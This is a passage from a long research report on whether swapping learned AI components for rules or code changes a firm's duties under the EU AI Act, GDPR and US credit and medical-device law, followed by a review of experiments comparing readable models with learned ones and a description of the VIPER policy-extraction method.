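### Which systems have duties, and from when

Taking a system outside the Act's definition of AI helps its developer only if the system was subject to duties under the Act. The Act bans some uses, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones and imposes transparency duties on a few others. The Commission expects most AI systems to fall into none of these groups.

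The bank from the earlier examples might gain little by replacing its network for spotting suspicious payments with rules. The network is an AI system, since the guidelines give fraud detection trained on past transactions as an example. But Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers credit scoring and makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank has no high-risk duties for this network to avoid. The Act's definition of an AI system would matter much more if the bank also used a network to decide who gets a loan. Data Protection Report sensibly advises firms to look first at what a tool is used for and only then at whether it counts as AI.

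The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 to delay some deadlines. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and national authorities firms needed weren't ready. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Most transparency duties kept their original date of August 2026.

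White & Case's summary of the main changes includes a narrower definition of "safety component", a category that can make a system high-risk, but doesn't mention the definition of an AI system. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Some developers' systems can therefore stop being high-risk without any change to their models.

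The Act gives some firms a reason to leave a learned component alone. As first adopted, it exempted most high-risk systems already in use on 2 August 2026 unless their owners later changed them substantially. Data Protection Report notes that a private firm's unchanged system could stay exempt indefinitely. A lender that replaced half of an old network with code might lose that exemption if the remaining half still made the system count as AI. This is an inference from the rule, since the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

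### Two scorecards on opposite sides of the line

In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) approach borderline cases by sorting systems by how much the data shape the path from input to output.

| Level | What the data decide | Examples | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hard-coded rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people fixed | Logistic regression | Unclear |
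| 2 | Which of several listed alternatives to use | Automatic choice of which facts to include | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees and learned rules (3a), nearest-neighbour methods (3b) | Yes |
| 4 | The features in which the rule works | Deep neural networks, language models | Yes |

The last column gives Poretschkin and Naeven's reading of the Act. They think the guidelines might put level 1 outside the Act's scope, but they also accept the argument that fitting numbers to data is already a form of inference. The scheme covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't show whether the Act covers expert systems.

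To test the scheme, they built two credit scorecards (points tables) from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both predict whether a borrower will fall more than 90 days behind on payments, and both leave out age and number of dependents for ethical reasons.

The method begins by dividing each fact into bands. The "weight of evidence" of a band is

ln(share of all good borrowers who fall in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in it).

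In the training data, 13.7% of good borrowers but 8.7% of defaulters had a monthly income of at least 9,900. The weight of that income band is therefore ln(13.7 ÷ 8.7), or about 0.45, and a positive weight means that people in the band are more likely than average to repay. Logistic regression then sets how much each fact counts, and a final step converts the results into points, scaled so that every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment.

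| | Semi-automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Who drew the bands | A decision-tree algorithm | The researchers |
| Who chose the facts | An algorithm that added the most useful fact at each step | The researchers |
| Who set the weights | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Points for none, one, or two or more payments 30–59 days late | 8, −13, −28 | 8, −14, −29 |
| Income bands | Eight, with limits such as 3,332.5 | Five, with limits such as 3,000 |
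| Chance of ranking a good borrower above a defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Level | 3a | 1 |

On the manual card, a borrower with two late payments has 37 points fewer than one with none, which divides the odds of repayment by 2^(37/20), or about 3.6. A customer could check this with a pocket calculator on either card. The two cards perform almost equally well on the measure in the table, though the semi-automated card does slightly better on one that gives more weight to finding the rare defaulters.

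Yet under Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis, the semi-automated card is an AI system and the manual card may not be. They classify a whole workflow by its highest level, so the decision tree that drew the income bands puts the card at level 3a, even though no tree runs when a customer applies. Classifying the card by its final regression alone would give the wrong answer. They add that human changes can alter the level. Merging two neighbouring bands leaves a structure that still comes from the data, but if an analyst discards the bands and draws new ones, the workflow loses the capability to infer.

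The manual card was also fitted to data. The researchers looked at tables of default rates for each band, then repeatedly moved the limits to raise a statistic that measures how well the bands separate good borrowers from bad. The tree did something very similar by computer. If that difference means that only the tree's card falls under the Act, a lender can avoid the Act by having staff do the fitting by hand, even though the customer gets nearly the same points either way.

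### Does code that came out of a model escape?

Paragraph 46 excludes fixed rules only if the system involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The Commission also explains that a feature of an AI system may be present during development and absent during use. These statements matter for replacement because much of the code that developers now install was produced using a model at some stage. The guidelines mention neither extraction nor code written by language models, so what follows is inference.

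The case for falling outside the scope of AI rules is strongest for code that people write from their own knowledge, without fitting anything to data. For example, a lender's system would be at level 0 if it were a written lending policy turned into twenty conditions.

Code extracted from a learned model probably still falls within the scope of AI rules. If the lender extracted a decision tree from its network, no person would have defined the tree's rules, and an algorithm would have built its structure from data, which is level 3a. This would be true even if the tree reproduced the network's decisions exactly, because it would be strange if rewriting the same decisions in another form ended the lender's duties.

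Code that a language model generates once is harder to classify under the Act. Suppose an engineer gives a language model the written lending policy and installs the function it writes. The argument for leaving this function outside the Act is that it infers nothing, the policy came from people, and the language model served as a programming tool, much like a compiler. The counterargument is that people may not have defined the rules "solely", because the model chooses how to fill any gaps in the policy. Even if no exclusion applies, a court would still have to find that the function infers how to produce its outputs before treating it as an AI system. The argument for leaving it out seems stronger if the function only restates the policy. If the engineer also gave the model past loans and asked it to find good thresholds, the code would come from data in much the same way as the extracted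 tree.

The formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's Borg system looks more like the second case, because the search tested candidates on records of past workloads. That process fits rather well with the wording in Recital 12 about deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

It would probably not be enough for an engineer to read and approve the generated code. Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis suggests that small changes to a rule leave its origin intact, and that only replacing it with human choices changes the result. By analogy, approving unchanged code wouldn't make the engineer its author.

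Nobody can tell from the finished program whether the Act applies, because that can depend on how the rules were produced. The same twenty conditions could be outside the Act if a credit officer wrote them but inside it if an algorithm did. A lender that wants to rely on the exclusion therefore needs records of how it arrived at the rules, since tests and reviews show only whether they work.

### Reverse AI-washing

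Firms engage in "AI-washing" when they market ordinary software, or the work of hidden staff, as AI. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "reverse AI-washing" to describe a firm adding a layer of rules or traditional software to an AI system so that it can claim the whole isn't AI. In their examples, a model could prepare the input for a set of rules that makes the decision, or generate data in advance for an ordinary keyword search. The risks would remain because the model's errors would pass into the rules.

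The drug-approval program in *Compiled AI* uses the first of these designs, with code applying a rule to facts that a language model supplies. Trooskens and colleagues don't present this as a way around any law, and an honest engineer might choose it for good reasons, so the design alone can't show a firm's motive.

The trick is also unlikely to work. Poretschkin and Naeven propose rating a product by its most inferential component, which would put any product that uses a language model in any part of the decision at level 4. Yew and colleagues think firms might try anyway, because nobody has clearly defined what counts as rule-based software. They cite estimates that complying may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines for breaking the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so firms have a reason to look for a lawful way to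 avoid the rules instead of ignoring them.

Yew and colleagues don't document a case of reverse AI-washing. They write that there was so far little evidence on record of firms avoiding the Act in any of the ways they describe, and they argue from other industries instead. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover. Their closest example is in a footnote on Workday, which sells recruitment software. Workday proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision, which might let it argue that merely combining AI signals isn't covered. The proposal was an attempt to influence a legal definition and doesn't show that Workday changed its software.

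A lender that really removes its network and writes its own rules hasn't disguised anything. But its lending decisions may still be worse than before, and the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them.

### Europe's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)'s rules on automated decisions apply whether or not a system uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Firms may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly agrees. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Replacing a neural network with a spreadsheet that adds up points leaves these duties in place, because both are automated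 processing.

Splitting the work between companies doesn't remove the duty to explain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A bank that bought a neural network's score and applied a one-line rule to it ("refuse below 600") would therefore gain little from the rule being readable.

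The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a firm must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. When she asked how the assessment was made, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court had to decide what else the company had to tell her. The court's expert recommended disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals used to assign those values. The expert also recommended providing a list of other people's scores from the year around her assessment, so that she could check the company's information.

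The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The firm must give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form so that people can challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A firm could publish a program's entire code and still fail to meet a duty to explain. Readable code helps the firm work out a true explanation, but the firm must still write one that a customer can use.

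The ruling also doesn't require an interpretable model. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. With the manual scorecard, a lender could say, "One late payment instead of two would have given you 15 more points." A lender with a neural network can produce a similar sentence by changing the number of late payments and running the network again. This explanation is post-hoc but accurate, because it reports what the network did. An explanation from a separate program that imitates the network is riskier, because if the imitation is wrong about this customer, the lender hasn't described the procedure it actually applied.

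The expert's list, with its formula and its fixed value for each interval, reads like the description of a points table, so the assessment in this case may not have come from an opaque model. The customer couldn't see the method because the company claimed trade secrecy, as the owner of COMPAS does. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's answer involves closed proceedings where trade secrets are an obstacle to disclosure.

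The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation in July 2026, when White & Case described the AI Act amendments.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

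The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to identify the main reasons for a decision made with a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average. For example, an applicant with two late payments and a monthly income of 4,000 gets −29 points for the late payments and −2 for the income on the manual scorecard. If the average applicant got 4 and 1 (invented figures), this applicant would be 33 points below average on late payments and 3 below on income, so the lender would put late payments first.

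Regulation B requires a lender to give accurate reasons for the outcome, but it doesn't prescribe a single method for identifying them or require the lender to explain how a factor lowered the score. It also leaves the choice of model open, so a lender may use a neural network and a post-hoc method if the resulting reasons are accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, addressed this difficulty in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, telling lenders that the complexity of their technology didn't excuse vague or missing reasons. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with some opaque models. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the true one. The circulars set out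 the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw them, but the duty to give reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

This is probably the strongest argument for an interpretable model in the laws discussed here. A lender can find the reasons for a scorecard's decision by subtraction, but with a neural network it has to show that its explanation method picks the right reasons for each applicant.

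### Software that advises doctors

US rules for medical software depend partly on whether a doctor can see the basis of a recommendation. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. In its guidance on this exclusion, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations and the data used to develop them.

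A points table for infection risk makes this review easy, since a doctor can see that fever added two points and decide that it shouldn't count for a patient who has just had surgery. The law requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but the model itself doesn't have to be readable, so a developer could in principle comply by describing a learned model well enough. A post-hoc explanation would have to give the doctor enough grounds to judge the recommendation, and a list of influential inputs might not do that.

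The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however it is built, so a hospital supplier that replaced an image-reading network with conventional code would still be selling a medical device.

The exclusion also rewards developers for how they present a product. Yew and colleagues cite an argument that firms can sometimes avoid medical device rules by putting a professional reviewer at the end of the process. They warn that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so a doctor who could review the basis of a recommendation may accept it without doing so.

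### Whether firms have changed their models

The laws give lenders a modest reason to prefer readable models, but there is much less evidence that they have made anyone switch. Credit scorecards are weak evidence of a switch, because a lender that uses one today may never have had a neural network to replace. Poretschkin and Naeven describe scorecards as classical tools that remain in wide use, and handbooks on building them appeared long before the AI Act.

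When the Commission consulted on the Act's definition of AI, credit industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether it should cover logistic regression. If they succeeded, lenders could keep their existing models. In their legal advice to businesses, Data Protection Report and White & Case both list practical steps that involve classifying systems, documenting decisions and updating schedules. Neither list includes replacing a model with code.

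As discussed earlier, Salesforce moved the display of legal notices into code partly so that its customers could satisfy auditors. This change had a legal motive, but the duty was only to show a notice. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, few developers of AI agents named compliance as their biggest challenge.

Better evidence on whether the Act pushes firms towards code may come after December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin for credit scoring but not for fraud detection. The same banks do both, often with similar methods. If the Act has this effect, banks in the EU should start dropping learned components from credit scoring faster than from fraud detection, and banks elsewhere should show no such difference. Supervisors who already collect lists of banks' models could check this, provided they record what each bank used before the deadline.

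## Experiments comparing rules with learned models on the same task

A bank that replaces its fraud-detection network with rules will want to know how many more frauds it will miss. Researchers can answer such questions by testing rules and learned models on the same task and cases. The results vary so much between tasks that they have supported two nearly opposite views. Cynthia Rudin, who compared a three-rule list with COMPAS, thinks readable models usually do as well as opaque ones in high-stakes decisions. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks hand-built knowledge does worse than learning in the long run.

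### Two general views

Rudin calls it a myth that a model has to be opaque to be accurate. Her claim covers data tables whose columns hold meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. She writes that on such data, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than a short rule list or a logistic regression. By 2018 she had worked on problems in health care, criminal justice, lending and power supply, and had not found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

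One of those problems was to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records more than a century old. On a fixed copy of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the models helped the team more. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that power engineers commented on the readable models and that their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, after which the predictions improved.

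*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into programs repeatedly helped at first, but then progress stalled. Methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge.

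Rudin and Sutton disagree less than it seems. Sutton's examples are games, speech and vision, where programs containing hand-built knowledge did worse. Rudin mostly defends readable models that an algorithm fitted to tabular data, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language. They leave open whether complex learned models will eventually outperform readable ones on tabular data too, as computing gets cheaper.

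### Three rules against a long questionnaire

The best-known experiment on Rudin's side compares COMPAS with the rule lists that CORELS produces. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. They split the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list fitted to the other nine. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge.

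| Method | What it uses | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | Age, sex, earlier offences | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | Answers to a long questionnaire | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| Always predicting "no new charge" | Nothing | About 54% | |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between tests, so the two methods tied. Both performed poorly, though, and were wrong about a third of the people.

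Experts designed COMPAS, so matching or beating it is little evidence of how rules compare with learned models. The same experiment included eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. When they limited CORELS to age and earlier offences, it produced the same two-rule list in all ten rounds and still did about as well as COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of studies on predicting reoffending, likewise finds that logistic regression and random forests perform similarly.

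The short list also leaves less room for typing errors, an advantage that accuracy on clean records doesn't measure. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* counts 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to prison. Rudin points out that typing errors add up over so many answers. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong and errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

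But the rule list, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, which is one of the most criticised features of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because Black defendants in these records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories (4.4 crimes against 2.6). Anyone reading the rule list can see how age and criminal history lead to the uneven errors. Being able to read the list doesn't settle whether it is fair to use those facts, which is a question about the specification.

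### Predicting what will happen to patients

Medicine has many more comparisons, usually between logistic regression and newer machine-learning methods. Logistic regression is also fitted to data, but a doctor can read its weights if there are only a few inputs. In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies comparing the two approaches. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a later review of heart patients, reports that the 2019 review found no difference in accuracy among studies with a low risk of bias. It found a difference only among studies with a high risk of bias, meaning that design flaws, such as testing a model on the same patients whose records were used to tune it, could distort the result.

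That pattern suggests that weak testing produced part of machine learning's apparent advantage. Weak testing also affects the review of heart patients, which found that machine learning predicted major bleeding and a combined measure of serious heart events slightly better than traditional risk scores. Every study in the review had a high risk of bias, and researchers had tested only one of the algorithms on patients from outside the original data. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reports similar weaknesses in cancer research, especially samples that were too small.

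*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict whether a stroke patient will fail to benefit from having a blocked artery reopened. The learned models it covers varied widely in performance. The review reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a patient with the bad outcome above a patient without it. Regression models averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine-learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.65, not far above guessing, to 0.98. The averages aren't a fair comparison because the models came from different studies with different patients. The review also mentions two studies in which machine learning did slightly better than regression.

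*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* concludes that neither approach is best everywhere and that improving the data would help more than making the models more complex. That seems right for tabular patient data, but the article accepts that machine learning is clearly superior on medical images and text.

### Why a simple model is often good enough

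The ties in criminal justice and medicine have a mathematical explanation. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f of a given kind for which

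error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ,

where both errors are measured on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 33% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 34%. When the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set tends to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that the outcome varies randomly in ways the inputs can't account for. For example, two people of the same age with the same record may behave differently because one of them finds a job.

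Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and a simpler one in 15%. Now flip each recorded outcome with a probability of 20%. The error rates become

0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26% and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%.

The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so a tolerance of three points now lets in the simpler model.

Noise also makes it harder to choose between models. The variance of the better model's errors rises from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. Semenova and colleagues proved that a bound on how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its training error grows with this variance. Complex models therefore tend to do well in training but worse on held-out cases, and a careful analyst who sees this switches to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of these simpler models come close to the best one among them, which Semenova and colleagues observed on 19 datasets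 and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions. Because so many models do well, an even simpler one is likely to do about as well.

The argument holds only if, as Rudin states explicitly, there is enough noise to make the Rashomon set large and simple models can approximate the complex ones well. The second condition can fail however noisy the data are. If a payment is suspicious only when four facts occur together, such as a new payee, a new device, a foreign address and a late hour, a model that scores each fact separately and adds up the scores will represent this badly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the same point about data in which such combinations dominate.

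Noise isn't strictly necessary either. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The data contain little noise, but the digits differ so clearly that almost any method can tell them apart.

How noisy a problem is also depends on which facts the table contains. If a court added interview notes to its records, some of what had looked random might become predictable, and a model that can read text might predict better than the rules. A tie between the two therefore shows only that the learned model found little more than the rules did in that table, and a learned model with better inputs might still do better.

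### What newer benchmarks show about tables

In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. Recent benchmarks weaken that claim if it is applied to tabular data in general, but they don't report results separately for noisy and clean data.

*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a rating that reflects how often one method beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the benchmark's 51 datasets were chosen from 1,053 to represent real tables. The rows below show tuned versions of the methods, each combining several models of the same kind.

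| Method | Kind of model | Elo | Average error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees added together | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Linear | Weighted sum of the inputs | 919 | 30.6% |

On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 650 points means the network should beat the linear model on about 98% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the last column matters more. The best method for a dataset typically has about 30% less error than a linear model. Losing that much accuracy could be serious for a lender or a hospital.

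Since then, tabular foundation models have moved to the top. These are neural networks, trained in advance, that can predict the missing column of a new table from its past cases without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that each of TabArena's ten leading methods is either a model of this kind or a highly tuned system that combines models automatically. It places TabPFN-3.5 84 Elo points above its rival TabFM, which means TabPFN-3.5 wins about 62% of the time. These are the developers' own results, and a win may be by a tiny margin. Still, the ranking is what we would expect from Sutton's argument.

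Linear models are a weak test of Rudin's claim, however, because she considers them too simple for most problems. For example, a linear model of reoffending has to raise or lower the predicted risk steadily with age. She prefers models such as generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. The predicted risk can then fall with age and level off, and a reader can see this on the curve.

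Additive models have done much better than linear ones in recent tests. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that also includes a term for each pair of inputs. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets. They also describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets, in which additive models were competitive in accuracy with five opaque methods.

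Dimitriadis and colleagues then tested how their model performs when conditions change. For 40 datasets, they removed a connected region of cases from the training data and tested on it, as if a lender had to judge a kind of borrower it had never served. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is encouraging for readable models, but the researchers were testing their own design and compared it with only one other model. A model with a term for every pair of inputs also becomes hard to read. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and 190 pair terms, and few people would check them all.

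*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. A type of additive model and a method that searches for formulas usually did best at predicting numbers. No method consistently led at sorting cases into two classes, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best. Methods that aimed for very short models also took much longer to train. A team that tries only one decision tree may therefore miss another interpretable model that would have worked.

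On tabular data, a well-chosen readable model is often nearly as accurate as an opaque one, but the best opaque models are now more accurate overall. A developer can no longer assume the two are equally accurate and has to measure the difference on their own data.

### A mostly rule-based driver

Unusually, a planner built largely from hand-written rules won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Entrants built planners, which choose a self-driving car's path, for traffic scenes recorded in four cities. One test compared the planned path with the one a human driver took. In the other two, the planner drove a simulated car among other vehicles, which repeated their recorded movements in one test and reacted to the car in the other. The overall score was the average of the three test scores.

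*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the competition's organisers, reports a score of 0.895 for the winner and 0.875, 0.848 and 0.829 for the next three entries. It lists the winner as "Rule-based + ML refinement", so rules alone did not win. The winning planner builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), a learned part adjusts only the more distant points on the path, which limits its effect on how the simulated car drives.

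The other three teams also combined the two approaches, adding an optimiser, a collision check or game theory to a learned model. The organisers concluded that learned planners needed this extra processing to drive in simulation. Rule-based planners were better at driving, though learned planners did better on the test that compared their paths with those of human drivers.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes the limits of the winning planner. The planner never changes lanes, because attempts often led to collisions while the car was between lanes. It also relies on detailed maps and precise information about surrounding objects, which a real car may not have. All the tests took place in one simulator, where objects could suddenly appear in front of the car if it drove faster than the original human driver. Other teams had already put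 learned planners on real roads, and the paper calls doing the same with rule-based planners a significant challenge.

The result shows that a simple formula competed better with learned planners in 2023 than expected. But the winners saw room for learned planners to improve, so the result can't establish which approach drives better in 2026.

### Who wrote the rules

Apart from nuPlan, nearly all the evidence in favour of readable models concerns models that an algorithm fitted to data. CORELS, for example, searches through possible rule lists until it can prove that none scores better on the training data than the best one it has found. This search uses a lot of computation, much as Sutton recommends, even though the resulting rule list is short.

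Rules that people simplify by hand can do worse at the same length. Angelino and colleagues used 325,800 New York police records to predict whether officers would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. Goel and colleagues had already produced a points rule for this task by cutting a regression from 7,705 variables to 98, keeping the three with the largest weights and rounding those weights. An officer would add 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity.

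With a threshold of 2 points, the hand-simplified rule found less than 25% of the weapons. The CORELS lists all found at least 40%, while selecting well under a quarter of the stops. With a threshold of 1 point, the hand-simplified rule found about as many weapons as the best CORELS list but selected more than 30% of the stops. Anyone could apply either kind of rule in seconds. The main difference is that CORELS chose its conditions together, while the researchers shortened a longer formula step by step.

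Doctors face the same difficulty when they build points tables from data. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding and removing variables and rounding the weights by hand before an algorithm helped him.

These experiments mostly tested rules that an algorithm derived from past cases. A lender that writes its own rules to fall outside the scope of the AI Act therefore can't use the results to predict how well those rules will perform.

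### What the tests leave out

Average performance over many cases is a poor measure of performance on rare ones. Each test in the COMPAS experiment covered about 690 people, so an event that affects one person in 10,000 would probably not appear. In the earlier bank example, 200 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent. If five of those frauds would have emptied a customer's account, a model could miss all five and its detection rate would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

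A learned model that works well on ordinary days can also fail in rare conditions. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. According to Rudin, BreezoMeter's machine-learning model rated the air as good for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. She thinks the US government's published air-quality index would have given a reliable result. One incident can't show that fixed indexes are better in emergencies, but average accuracy over a normal year would have hidden this failure.

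Benchmarks also measure a model once, on data that don't change. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that TabArena's tasks draw training and test cases from the same distribution. Such tests leave out upkeep, such as adjusting a threshold for inflation, adding a rule for a new kind of fraud or retraining a network when customers change their habits. A comparison of upkeep would have to follow both versions for years and count the hours of work and the errors that each repair introduced. A single score also leaves out benefits like the one Rudin's team had in New York, where readable models helped people correct the data.

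### Which tasks suit rules

Rules are most likely to work well when a few meaningful quantities carry most of the useful information. Google's formula for Borg, for example, uses only two numbers for each machine. Short models also suit predictions about reoffending or illness, because chance limits how accurate any method can be. Images and ordinary language are much harder to put into rules, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and people can describe the same fact in many ways. Invoices fall in between, since they are text with a fairly regular layout. A later section covers an experiment on them.

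Any fixed component, whether a rule or a trained network, works better in stable conditions. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. That clue could raise the network's score at one hospital and cause errors at another. A rule about a patient's age would probably work better across hospitals, but a rule based on one hospital's own billing codes might not. In open settings such as city streets, rule writers must anticipate situations they have never seen, and a learned planner's training data may not include those situations either.

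Developers can often find out with little effort whether a readable model is worth looking for. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is likely to succeed. If a neural network performs far better than the other models, replacing it with rules will probably reduce accuracy.

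## Experiments converting trained networks and searches into programs

If a neural network clearly outperforms every readable model a team has tried, the team can still try to convert the network itself into a program. Researchers have extracted programs from networks that play simple games and networks that do arithmetic, and control engineers have been converting optimisers into tables for more than twenty years. The resulting programs are usually easier to check than the originals, but many are too long for a person to read, and some have faults that the originals didn't have.

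### A decision tree that imitates a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted controllers that a computer could verify. Decision trees suit this purpose but are hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a method that trained a tree directly scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a network first and used it as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

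1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state of the game with the network's move.
2. VIPER draws a weighted sample of these records and fits a decision tree to it.
3. The tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, VIPER records the move the network would have made there.
4. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones, draws a new sample and fits a new tree.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

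The tree has to play in step 3 because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. Records of the network's own games don't show what to do in those states.

The weights in the sample reflect how much a mistake would cost. For a state s, the weight is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all moves a,

where V(s) is the future score if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the future score if the player first makes move a and the network then takes over. Suppose the network would score 5 more points from some position in the video game Pong. If the ball is far away, even the worst move might leave 4.9 points, so the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might leave 4 points, so the weight is 1 and VIPER draws this position ten times as often (the numbers are invented).

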